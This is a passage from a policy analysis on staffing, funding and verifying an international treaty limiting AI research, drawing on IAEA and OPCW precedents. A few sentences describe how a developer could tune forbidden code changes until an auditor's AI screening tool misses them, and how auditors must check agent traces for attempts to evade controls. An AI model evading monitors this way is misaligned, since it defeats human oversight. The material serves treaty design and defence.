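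The OPCW is much smaller. For 2026, OPCW (2025) set a budget of €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification. The draft for the previous year, in OPCW (2024), was €87.6 million. This affects inspections. In its statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW noted that the organisation planned only 210 industry inspections for 2026, compared with 241 a year before the pandemic, and asked it to return to 241 in 2027. The budget follows a policy of zero nominal growth, so inflation reduces what it can buy. Governments can therefore weaken an inspectorate by holding down its budget, without breaking its treaty.

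Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* added that a separate unit to investigate rogue agents would get £40 million.

The American testing centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the funding at $15 million because it counts half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has more than three times the staff. CAISI partly makes up for its smaller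 staff by borrowing evaluators from other agencies. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, according to Edwards's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026).

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year. His bill would provide $20 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

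The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Like the British and American bodies, it was not set up to count chips or search a foreign developer's code for treaty violations.

### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a treaty covers 30 large data centres and 20 developers. At each data centre, the audit body keeps four inspectors on duty day and night: one at the entrance, one in the chip halls, one with the network equipment and one watching the cameras. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,750 of them after holidays, sick leave and routine training. Each post needs five people, so the 30 sites need 600 inspectors (30 × 4 × 5). Six code auditors for each developer add 120.

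The audit body also needs analysts, interviewers, lawyers and translators. One for every four inspectors and auditors would add 180 people, bringing the total to 900. Adding 15 per cent to cover recruits in training, long absences and vacancies raises it to 1,035. At the IAEA's average of about €154,000 per employee, this staff would cost roughly €159 million a year before equipment, nearly twice the OPCW's budget.

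The 600 site inspectors would outnumber the IAEA's 350, although the IAEA covers more than 1,300 locations. More are needed because they would stay on site. Filling 120 posts around the clock takes 131,400 eight-hour shifts a year, more than nine times the number of days IAEA inspectors spend in the field. The IAEA can rely on visits because its seals and cameras keep working between them.

| Assumption changed | Site inspectors | Code auditors | Together |
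|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 120 | 720 |
| Twelve code auditors per developer | 600 | 240 | 840 |
| Two resident inspectors per site | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Monthly five-day visits by four inspectors | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| 300 sites | 6,000 | 120 | 6,120 |

The row with two resident inspectors follows the American practice at commercial nuclear power plants, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. The row with monthly visits assumes that each inspector spends 40 days a year in the field, as at the IAEA. Either would need hundreds fewer people, but a developer could move chips or replace equipment while nobody was watching. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready to use now but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

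The number of sites changes the total most because it is so uncertain. The MIRI draft covers any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which could mean thousands of sites, and no organisation could staff four permanent posts at each. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets.

A developer could most easily hide research in small clusters. The audit body could keep permanent inspectors at the 30 largest sites and visit others at random. If there were 1,000 smaller sites and two inspectors spent two days at a tenth of them each year, the visits would take 400 inspector-days. That would require ten more inspectors at the IAEA's rate of 40 days per inspector per year. A one-in-ten chance of a visit each year wouldn't stop all cheating, but it would make hiding research in a declared cluster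 riskier.

Challenge inspections would need their own reserve of inspectors. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 a year in any one country. If each inspection took ten people two working weeks, 20 would take 2,000 inspector-days and require another 50 inspectors. The audit body couldn't take these inspectors from the permanent posts, because a violator could then arrange a false alarm at one site to draw inspectors away from another.

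### Competing with the laboratories for staff

The 120 code auditors would be the hardest people to hire. That is more than the entire technical staff of an institute the size of Britain's, and equal to about one in 40 of the estimated 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. National authorities and independent evaluators such as METR would want to hire the same people.

Public bodies can't match the laboratories' pay. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Congress in July that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. OPCW's *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)* advertised the organisation's top verification job in 2026 at about $15,952 a month, or $191,000 a year. If a laboratory would pay a good code auditor $1 million a year, matching that for all 120 auditors would cost about $97 million a year more than paying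 them the verification director's salary. It would also cause resentment among the lawyers and analysts who work alongside them.

Some people will accept less money for work they think is important. Xander Davies leads a team at the British institute that tries to break AI models' safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that he chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Leading members of its staff have come from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is encouraging, but the institute has about 100 people, and an international inspectorate would need far more such staff and would have to send many of them abroad.

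Kratsios proposes "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. The OPCW already works similarly. Its *Policy and Legal Coordination Officer* vacancy offers a first contract of two years and describes a "non-career organisation with limited staff tenure". Short contracts bring in people who know current methods, which is valuable when training code changes quickly. But suppose an auditor needs six months to learn a developer's code and three months to hand over to a successor. A two-year contract then gives 15 months of full work, and the audit body must employ 192 people to have 120 fully productive at any time. Four-year contracts would cut that to about 148.

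A treaty that only required reports could be harder to staff than a ban. Scher and colleagues expect some researchers to lose their jobs under a ban, and the audit body could hire them. If laboratories only had to report, they would keep growing and would compete with the audit body for every qualified auditor.

### Independence and clearance

Most people who can read frontier training code have worked for a frontier developer, and many still own shares in one. An auditor who inspects a former employer knows where to look, but may be too friendly to former colleagues or hold a grudge against them. If the auditor inspects a rival instead, a bad report could raise the value of any shares they still own in the former employer. Auditors should sell their shares or hand them to an independent trustee before they start. They could explain a former employer's code to the team, but someone else should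 sign the findings.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to be set before a case arises, or a government can use a conflict as an excuse to remove someone. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and the centre had no permanent head in November.

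Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff now also report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will soften findings that embarrass the technology industry, while others hope closeness to the president will bring more money. No large contributor or state under inspection should be able to dismiss an audit body's director on its own.

The audit body also needs income that a member can't cut off after an unwelcome report. Chip owners could pay it directly. For example, a yearly fee of $50 on each of four million registered chips would raise $200 million, and the fee would be tiny compared with the price of an H100, about $30,000. But the audit body would then have an incentive to favor the industry's growth, because its own income would grow too. States could reduce this incentive by fixing the budget for five years and returning any surplus.

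Security clearance is harder to solve, because each government clears people for its own secrets and there is no common clearance. The United States is unlikely to clear a Chinese engineer for a laboratory that does military work, and China is unlikely to clear an American for one of its own. For challenge inspections, the MIRI draft would use inspectors chosen from lists kept in advance and approved by both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection.

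This double approval would require many more candidates than places. If each government independently rejected 30 per cent of candidates, both would accept 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), and the audit body would need about 245 qualified people to fill 120 places. Engineers from countries that both governments trust would have an advantage, although most of them would have gained their experience at American or Chinese companies.

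A government that shares intelligence usually forbids the recipient to pass it on without permission, so an American tip about a hidden site might reach the audit body's analysts but not the Chinese member of the inspection team. The audit body could ask the government for a version that gives the location but not the source. It would also need penalties for leaks. IAEA staff face criminal punishment for breaking confidentiality rules, but only if some country's courts are willing to hear the case.

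### Auditors' own AI tools

AI tools would save the most time in code auditing, where staff are scarcest. If they halved the time it takes to read code, the audit body could manage with 60 code auditors instead of 120. That would reduce the total of 720 inspectors and auditors by only 8 per cent, because the tools can't replace inspectors on site.

Auditors couldn't use an AI model hosted by a developer they inspect, because the developer could see from their questions what they suspected. They would need a model on their own computers, disconnected from the internet, which probably means one whose weights are public. But a developer that guessed which model the auditors used could test a forbidden change against its own copy and rewrite the change until the model found nothing wrong.

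Suppose a screening tool marks 9,000 of 10,000 changes as harmless and people read the other 1,000. If the changes include 20 violations and the tool misses a tenth of them, two go unread. A developer that had practised against the tool might get all 20 past it. Auditors should therefore also read a random sample of the changes marked harmless.

Records of agents' work also take longer to check than finished code. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can reach the right final answer after making a huge mistake along the way. An auditor who wants to know whether an agent tried to evade its controls has to read the whole sequence of steps. AI tools may therefore help auditors check more without reducing the number of auditors needed.

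### Equipment that does not exist yet

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. The table uses published estimates of development time and assumes that work begins in January 2027.

| Equipment | Estimated time | Ready if work starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and seals | None | At once |
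| Joint monitoring of data-centre entrances | Under two years | By the end of 2028 |
| Sealed security processors for existing chips | One to two years to develop, one to fit | 2029 to early 2030 |
| Chips that prove their location | Two to four years | 2029 to early 2031 |
| A data centre both sides trust for reruns | About five years | 2032 |

These dates are optimistic because the estimates assume serious funding and political support. The sealed processor, for example, would need a design that American and Chinese engineers had both examined and a factory that both governments trusted. If 30 sites had 20,000 chips each and each device served eight chips, the factory would have to make 75,000 devices. A flaw discovered after installation could require replacing all of them.

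Baker and colleagues write that tamper-proof server cases also still need work, and they suggest that companies and government institutes run pilot projects. These projects wouldn't need a treaty. A government could start with one of its own data centres, where a failure would reveal less to a rival.

Organisational problems can delay the system as much as engineering problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework describes its highest levels as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Even after the devices were finished, the audit body would need technicians who could install them, recognise faults and distinguish faults from sabotage.

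The audit body would need its largest workforce at the start, before the equipment is ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with more access can often substitute for missing technology. If sensors and sealed processors later let one inspector do the work of four at each site, the 600 posts would fall to 150. Two-year contracts would suit these site inspectors, since the audit body could let many contracts expire as the equipment arrived. The code auditors would need longer contracts, because no device in the table can determine what a change to training code does.

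## States with few resources

An agreement between the United States and China would not hold for long if developers could work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect that without worldwide enforcement, the closest developer outside the two countries would catch up, probably within a couple of years. The limits would therefore have to cover nearly every state, including many that have no AI regulator and little chance of hiring an expert. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Many governments couldn't match that, and AI laboratories pay more.

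### Complying and being verified

A state with no AI chips or AI researchers automatically complies with a research ban, but other states can't know that it complies unless someone can check. Conversely, foreign inspectors might count every chip in a country whose government has no law against misusing them.

The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect this difference. For 2025 it concluded that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use in 75 states, according to the Egyptian news site Elbalad. For another 63 states, which accept the same wider inspections, it reached that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material. The narrower conclusion does not imply wrongdoing. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reports the agency's view that it can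 rule out secret activities only where a state has accepted the Additional Protocol as well as ordinary safeguards. An AI audit body would need similarly graded conclusions, since a finding of "no violations" means little in a country where inspectors had no right to search.

A state's wealth does not reliably predict whether it will have trouble with declarations, since even the US government has no legal right to most of the figures they would contain.

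### Three kinds of state

Oxford researchers surveyed the largest cloud companies in 2025 and found data centres specialised for AI in only 32 countries. Most other states probably have few AI researchers as well. Such a state would declare that it has no cluster above the limit, name an official the audit body can call, and list any university groups or companies that train general-purpose models. The whole declaration might fit on one page.

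The risk in these countries comes from people who use chips abroad. Anyone with $6,000 could rent the 2,000 chip-hours that the agent needed to find its 20 per cent saving. Satellites and power meters monitoring the person's own country would not detect this, so the national authority would depend on reports from the cloud company or the state where the chips are.

States that host foreign-owned data centres have the hardware but may not know who uses it. They would declare the owner, the number of chips, the power supply, the large training runs and the customers' countries. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and trained models there on about 300 rented servers, getting around American export controls. The MIRI draft requires each state to report large training runs by any "entity within its jurisdiction".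 Under that rule, Malaysia could have assumed that China would report the training because the developer was Chinese, and China could have assumed that Malaysia would because the servers were there.

A treaty could require the host state to report a developer's run and the developer's home state to report the project. The audit body would then match the two reports, as the IAEA does when it compares senders' and receivers' reports of nuclear shipments.

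The hardest states to monitor would be those with skilled researchers and a weak regulator. They would have to declare their developers, the computing power those developers rent at home and abroad, and how much of the research AI agents do. But a regulator that can't read training code would have to forward whatever the laboratory wrote without being able to check it. The likely violation is also small enough to run on a good university department's hardware, since developers worked out many recent innovations with fewer than eight H100s.

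A developer could also spread itself over several countries, with its researchers in one, its chips in another and its registration in a third. Shipowners have done this for decades, with many registering their ships in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands whatever their own nationality. A company in Virginia runs the Liberian register. A government that earns fees from each registration has a reason not to examine applicants closely.

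### Small quantities protocols

States with very little nuclear material and no nuclear plant can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of their duties under safeguards. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the 1974 version suspended both the state's first report on its nuclear material and the inspections. The IAEA therefore couldn't check that a state qualified, and it agreed to the protocol unless it had information that cast doubt on the state's claim.

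In 2005 the IAEA's board decided this was a weakness and approved a new text that restored the report and the right to inspect. But each state with the old text had to agree to the change individually, and some still have not after more than twenty years. By June 2025, 86 states had a protocol with the new text and 13 still had the old one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Elbalad reports that 11 states still had the old text at the end of 2025.

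The IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about states that still have the old protocol text. This may have put some pressure on them, since their number fell by four during 2025. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) urged the remaining states to update or give up their protocols. Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations has published a similar appeal, so this is one of the few points about safeguards on which the EU and Russia agree.

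Saudi Arabia is the clearest example of what can go wrong. It kept the old text while it built its first research reactor and gave up the protocol only in 2024. The exemption depended on how much nuclear material a country had, so a country with very little could qualify even if it had large nuclear plans.

An AI treaty could similarly exempt states with no clusters from paperwork, but they should still have to admit inspectors. The exemption should end when a state approves a large data centre, before the chips arrive. Developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so a state that files once a year could go from having no clusters to having a very large one between two declarations. The treaty should also let members change the exemption for everyone at once, without waiting for every state to sign.

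### Help with laws and accounts

The IAEA trains the officials who keep national accounts of nuclear material. In the year to June 2025, it held more than 20 training events for over 358 experts from 147 states, an average of fewer than three per state. About 127 states file their reports through the agency's secure web portal.

A programme called COMPASS gives more intensive help. It began work with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana in January 2024. Over the following reporting year, it ran 20 activities for the four countries, including two reviews of their regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reported in November that this first regular cycle was complete.

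COMPASS is a good model for teaching an AI regulator to check a declaration, but it is slow. If each cycle covers four states and lasts more than two years, reaching 40 states would take more than 20 years. It also relies on support from 18 partners (17 governments and the European Commission). The published figures count courses and missions, so they don't show whether the countries' nuclear accounts have become more accurate.

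A lack of laws is harder to fix than a lack of skills. Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has to make the ban binding on people in its territory. By the early 2020s, more than twenty years after the convention took effect, roughly 120 of the 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures, while more than 30 had reported none. The OPCW had offered model laws and visits from legal advisers. Nearly all members had named a national authority, which a minister can do by letter. Passing a law requires drafters and time in parliament, and a country with no chemical industry has little reason to prioritize one over other bills, such as those on health.

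The same would probably happen with AI. A treaty could reduce the work by including a short model law with powers to license data centres, demand records and admit inspectors. It could also allow large chip shipments only into countries that have passed the law, so that those with the most to monitor would have the strongest reason to pass it.

The UN Security Council took a more forceful approach in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A committee collects reports and passes requests for help to governments and organisations that might provide it. Almost every UN member has sent at least one report, so the reporting duty has worked well. The assistance has worked less well because the committee has no large aid budget of its own, and many requests have lacked the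 detail a donor needs or have found no donor.

### Sharing the duties and the costs

Small states could have fewer duties, as under the small quantities protocols, but the treaty would need a better test of which states qualify. The IAEA estimates how long a state would need to get material for a bomb by each possible route, and puts more effort into routes that would take two years or less than into those that would take at least five. An AI audit body could do the same with breakout time, if anyone can estimate it. Russia objects that the IAEA's method remains an experiment by the agency's staff until the board has decided on it. To avoid that dispute, negotiators could define the tiers by the number of chips in a country, which leaves less to officials' judgement.

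The computing threshold would also determine how many small states have anything to report. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals to regulate training runs above thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the rate used for the MIRI limits, 16 H100s would reach the lowest figure in under two days and the highest in about 50 years. A low threshold would burden universities in dozens of countries that have no inspectors, but setting it high would leave almost everything outside the leading states unmonitored.

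Regional inspectorates would let small countries share experts. Six Caribbean states already have a joint aviation authority, because none of them could easily staff one alone. Ten states sharing an engineer who cost $500,000 a year would each pay $50,000. Africa has the beginnings of a nuclear safeguards network: the African Commission on Nuclear Energy and Finland's nuclear regulator run a joint training programme. But neighbours often compete for the same investors, and a regional body may be lenient with a data centre that any of its members would be glad to have. The audit body should therefore still be able to visit by itself.

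A common fund could pay for inspections that a host state can't afford. One possible formula comes from the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which charges members mainly by the capacity of their reactors. A country with no reactors that pays the UN's minimum rate owes nothing. An AI fund could charge by number of chips instead, but the formula should be easy to change because chip numbers can double while parliaments are still debating an amendment. Under the UK Government's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026), a change to the nuclear convention takes effect only after every party has ratified it.

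When chips are used remotely, duties on cloud companies and chip exporters would do more than any help for regulators. A cloud company knows who pays for the chips, and a few companies supply much of the market. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that train large models, but it never finalized the rule. European governments took a similar approach to badly run ships. Since 1982 their ports have inspected foreign vessels regardless of flag and detained the unsafe ones.

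Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stricter version for AI in 2023. An international body would certify countries whose regulation was good enough, and members would refuse to sell chips to uncertified countries or buy products made with their AI. Moving to a lax country would then be much less profitable. These restrictions would also punish honest poor countries that couldn't meet the standard in time, so those countries would need help and a long transition. Cloud companies have their own reasons to overlook a large customer's violations, so their reports should go to the host state as well as to the exporter's government.

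Finally, states could get chips in return for monitoring. Under a similar bargain in nuclear treaties, countries that give up weapons get help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. According to the Vienna Group of Ten, a group of mostly European governments, 146 IAEA members, including 35 of the least developed countries, have taken part in the agency's technical cooperation. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions where that isn't enough. The United States already trades chips on these terms. In November 2025 it let two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

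Poorer states could get free computing time on monitored chips abroad instead of building their own clusters, each of which would give inspectors another site to watch. At $3 per chip-hour, running 100 chips all year would cost about $2.6 million. This is cheaper than building and guarding a data centre, but the provider could cut off access during a dispute.

### A regulator with five people

Suppose a state has a five-person regulator and one foreign-owned data centre with 2,000 H100 chips, which cost about $60 million. The site is 125 times the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would allow to go undeclared. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the chips would pass the draft's threshold for monitoring (10²² FLOP) in three and a half hours and its threshold for a ban (10²⁴ FLOP) in about two weeks.

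The data centre's owner should make the main declaration, because it has the records. Every three months it would send the same list of chips, customers and training jobs to the regulator and the audit body on the same day. The developers who rent the chips would declare their research to their own national authorities. A condition in the data centre's licence would be enough to bind the owner, if the state's law lets the regulator set one.

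The five officials could still compare the owner's list with customs records and electricity bills, and count the chips. If 100 of the 2,000 chips were missing, two people could check 58 randomly chosen serial numbers in a day and have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

Constant surveillance is not possible, because staffing a single post day and night would take all five people. Cameras, seals and a power meter would have to cover the times when no one is on duty, and the audit body would inspect. If it sent two inspectors for three days every quarter, the visits would take 24 inspector-days a year, about 60 per cent of the days an IAEA inspector spends in the field. At €154,000 per employee, that comes to roughly €92,000. A yearly fee of $50 per chip would raise $100,000 from the owner and cover nearly all of the cost.

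| Task | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| List of chips, customers and training jobs | Owner | Owner |
| Declaration of the research | Developers who rent the chips, through their home states | Developers |
| Licence, customs records and chip counts | The five-person regulator | Host state, with training from a common fund |
| Quarterly visits, cameras, seals and power meter | Audit body | Owner, through the chip fee; the common fund covers any shortfall |
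| Review of training code | Audit body | Audit body's general budget |

Under the paper version of the MIRI draft, the host would owe the audit body nothing. But the American and Chinese inspectors who approve training runs might have to live at the site, since a training run on its chips could exceed the monitoring threshold in an afternoon. The host couldn't overrule an inspector who blocked a local university's project.

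The regulator would also have little power over the owner. The data centre might be one of the largest foreign investments in the country, so revoking its licence would hurt the regulator's own government first. The chip exporter could threaten to withhold spare parts and replacements, which would do the host much less harm. This is another reason to give exporters some of the duties.

### The fairness dispute

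Many governments suspect the leading states want rules that would keep everyone else behind, and the MIRI draft gives them grounds for this. American and Chinese companies could keep the models they have already trained above 10²⁴ FLOP, but a company in Nairobi or São Paulo could never train one. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, which might let newcomers catch up with less computing. Other states could join the Executive Council, but Scher and colleagues expect seats to depend on "relative negotiation advantages", which poor countries seldom have.

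Many countries have had little say in recent AI rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put more than 100 countries in a middle tier and capped their imports of advanced AI chips. Those countries had no vote on the rule, and the Trump administration dropped it in May, just before companies had to comply. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven leading international AI governance initiatives.

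Governments in these regions have mostly asked for access to AI and a say in its governance. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy concentrates on skills, data and computing for development. At the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warned against letting AI become a privilege of a few countries. In 2024, China sponsored a UN resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, and more than 140 states joined it. There is a similar dispute in nuclear diplomacy, where the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Safeguards* (2025) objects to "unilaterally imposed prescriptions" and insists on solutions negotiated by all sides.

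Supporters of limits reply that the leaders would give up more than anyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This argument is partly convincing. The leaders would lose the chance to build the next generation of models, but they would keep the best current models and all the income from them.

Poor countries also have a lot to lose if AI research gets out of control. The Kenyan researcher Cecil Abungu and colleagues have argued that governments in the global South should take highly capable AI seriously for their own sake. A rogue agent that attacks hospitals or banks can cross borders, and a country with few security engineers would take longer to recover. Some governments seem to agree. Kenya and South Africa were among the first to sign the leaders' statement in September 2026.

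The draft also leaves some room for development, because the audit body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology. States that only want to use AI in their clinics and schools would lose little, but cheap access to other countries' models would not make up for the much larger loss to states that hope to build their own AI industries.

The objection is strongest against a permanent cap that two governments control. It is much weaker against a duty to report automated research, because the leading states would have by far the most to report. Elected council seats, as in the website version, and a date for reviewing the cap would partly answer the objection. Negotiators have a practical reason to make such concessions, because a government that resents the rules can stay in the agreement and put off writing its implementing law for twenty years. Other states would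 struggle to tell whether it was stalling or lacked the lawyers to write the law.

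## From a suspicion to a finding and a response

Suppose an informant tells China that an American developer's agents are rewriting training code in a building the developer never declared. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, China would notify the United States of its concern and send copies to the audit body's director and Executive Council. The United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days to explain. Scher and colleagues halved that because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

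If the explanation doesn't satisfy China, it can ask the Council to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection. A state with credible information can also request an inspection immediately. The United States would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, other members could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would stop chips from being taken out but not code. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

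The Council itself has no deadline, and Article X requires its consensus for every challenge inspection. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The version on If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter still. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If the MIRI draft adopted this rule for a council of two, neither member could vote to stop an inspection, and each country could inspect the other up to 20 times a year. Washington and Beijing would probably both dislike that, but the rule would at least prevent them from blocking inspections of their own laboratories.

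### Why most alarms are false

If violations are rare, most of the sites flagged by even a good test will be innocent. Suppose the audit body monitors 200 sites and two are breaking the rules. Its test, perhaps a comparison of power use with declared jobs, catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two violators and 9.9 of the 198 innocent sites, so about two of its roughly 12 alarms will be real.

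| Violators among 200 sites | Alarms | Real alarms | Chance that a flagged site is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7 | 1.8 | 15 per cent |
| 10 | 18.5 | 9 | 49 per cent |
| 20 | 27 | 18 | 67 per cent |

Nobody knows the number in the first column, so two governments can both calculate correctly and still disagree about the same alarm. A government that expects widespread cheating will think the alarm is probably right, while one that trusts its rivals will think it is probably wrong.

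If the audit body checks the 12 flagged sites again with an equally accurate but independent method, about 1.6 violators and half an honest site will fail again on average, so a site that fails both tests has a 77 per cent chance of being a violator. But the two tests together miss 19 per cent of violators, compared with 10 per cent for the first test alone. The second test also adds nothing if the same harmless safety experiment produces a false positive on both.

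The limit of 20 inspections makes this screening necessary. If all 200 sites were in one country and the audit body tested them every three months, it would get about 47 alarms a year, more than twice the number it could inspect. The automatic triggers in the Uppsala design would have the same problem. A 15 per cent chance of a violation is a good reason to ask for an explanation and the job records, but a poor one for sanctions. If a government bombed every flagged site, ten of the sites it hit would be innocent.

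The audit body could also require stronger evidence before the first test raises an alarm. If the test flagged only 1 per cent of honest sites but caught only 60 per cent of violators, there would be about three alarms, and more than a third would be real. The better choice depends on whether a government is more afraid of missing a violation or of making a false accusation.

### Three inspections or seven

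The United States and the Soviet Union argued over on-site inspections in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. An inspection could settle the question, but it could also be used for spying. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

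Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. A made-up example supports him. If there had been 100 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, seven inspections would have had a 7 per cent chance of exposing one secret test, and three would have had a 3 per cent chance. The limit of 20 in the MIRI draft is a similar judgement, and Scher and colleagues describe the draft's figures as their best guesses.

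Politicians can also exploit real technical doubts. A bomb exploded in a large underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Opponents of a test ban assumed that hiding tests this way would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Daley expects the same with AI, including demands meant to block an agreement but presented as engineering requirements. For example, an opponent could insist that a treaty must detect any 2,000 chip-hours of secret experiments. No known method can do that, so the opponent could call every possible treaty unverifiable.

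Daley argues more broadly that more assurance can expose more secrets. A data centre may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces at once. An inspector who checks one training run there could learn how fast the state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Even a series of totals alone may reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially if a rival stores the figures and analyses them years later with better AI. A state that fears this will allow less access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. The rival's politicians then demand more intrusive checks, and the fear of spying grows. Better analytical tools help both inspectors and spies, so a technical advance could make agreement harder.

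Daley proposes monitoring channels that reveal only whether a state is complying and let that state see what inspectors collected and kept. He also wants joint tests of evasion methods, with a trusted panel publishing how likely each is to succeed. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades. Daley admits that nobody knows whether such channels would withstand a hostile state.

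His example is a duty to declare large training runs, and he assumes that both governments want early warning from each other. A limit on research would be harder to verify, because the code that proves a violation may itself be the secret a government wants to protect. AI Frontiers proposes relying on inspectors with full access, and argues that sceptics exaggerate the problem by asking for tools that protect every secret and also withstand attacks by a state. But politicians would have to defend such intrusive inspections at home.

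Negotiators could settle part of this in advance by agreeing on a standard of proof for each response. For instance, reasonable suspicion might be enough for extra monitoring, while sanctions would require two independent kinds of evidence.

### The ladder of responses

Once the Council has found a violation, Article XI lets it order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

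Under the draft, it is harder to take mild measures against a leading member than to attack it. If the consensus rule covers findings too, the United States could veto a finding against an American laboratory, and with it any order that depended on that finding. But Article XII lets a single state take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but if the attacker is on the Council, it could veto any criticism. It would be safer to exclude the accused state from the vote and make the first responses automatic.

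*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests automatic responses, such as revoking the licences that chips need to run or having chips switch themselves off when they reach a computing limit. These would be fast, but they depend on secure chips that nobody has built yet.

### Inspections nobody requests

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have been able to demand a challenge inspection since 1997, but none has ever done so. The OPCW still prepares for one because its review conferences have repeatedly asked it to. Governments have reason to hold back, since the accuser has to name a place and may reveal how it learned of the suspected violation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. After almost thirty years without a request, merely making one would look hostile.

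On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Douma, and a week later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. An inspection would have been easier to defend legally, but it might not have found much, because OPCW investigators already on their way to Douma took another week to reach the site after arriving in Damascus.

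The Chemical Weapons Convention has no real enforcement mechanism because it assumes that states willing to join will also comply, according to al-bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes a dilemma* (2020). Syria joined under pressure in 2013, after a nerve-agent attack that killed hundreds. In January 2026, over a year after the government that ran Syria's chemical weapons programme fell, OPCW staff visited a Syrian military base to examine undeclared items, some of which may count as chemical weapons. In March, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 other sites may have been involved in the programme, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). Syria's new government is helping the inspectors, which the old one rarely did.

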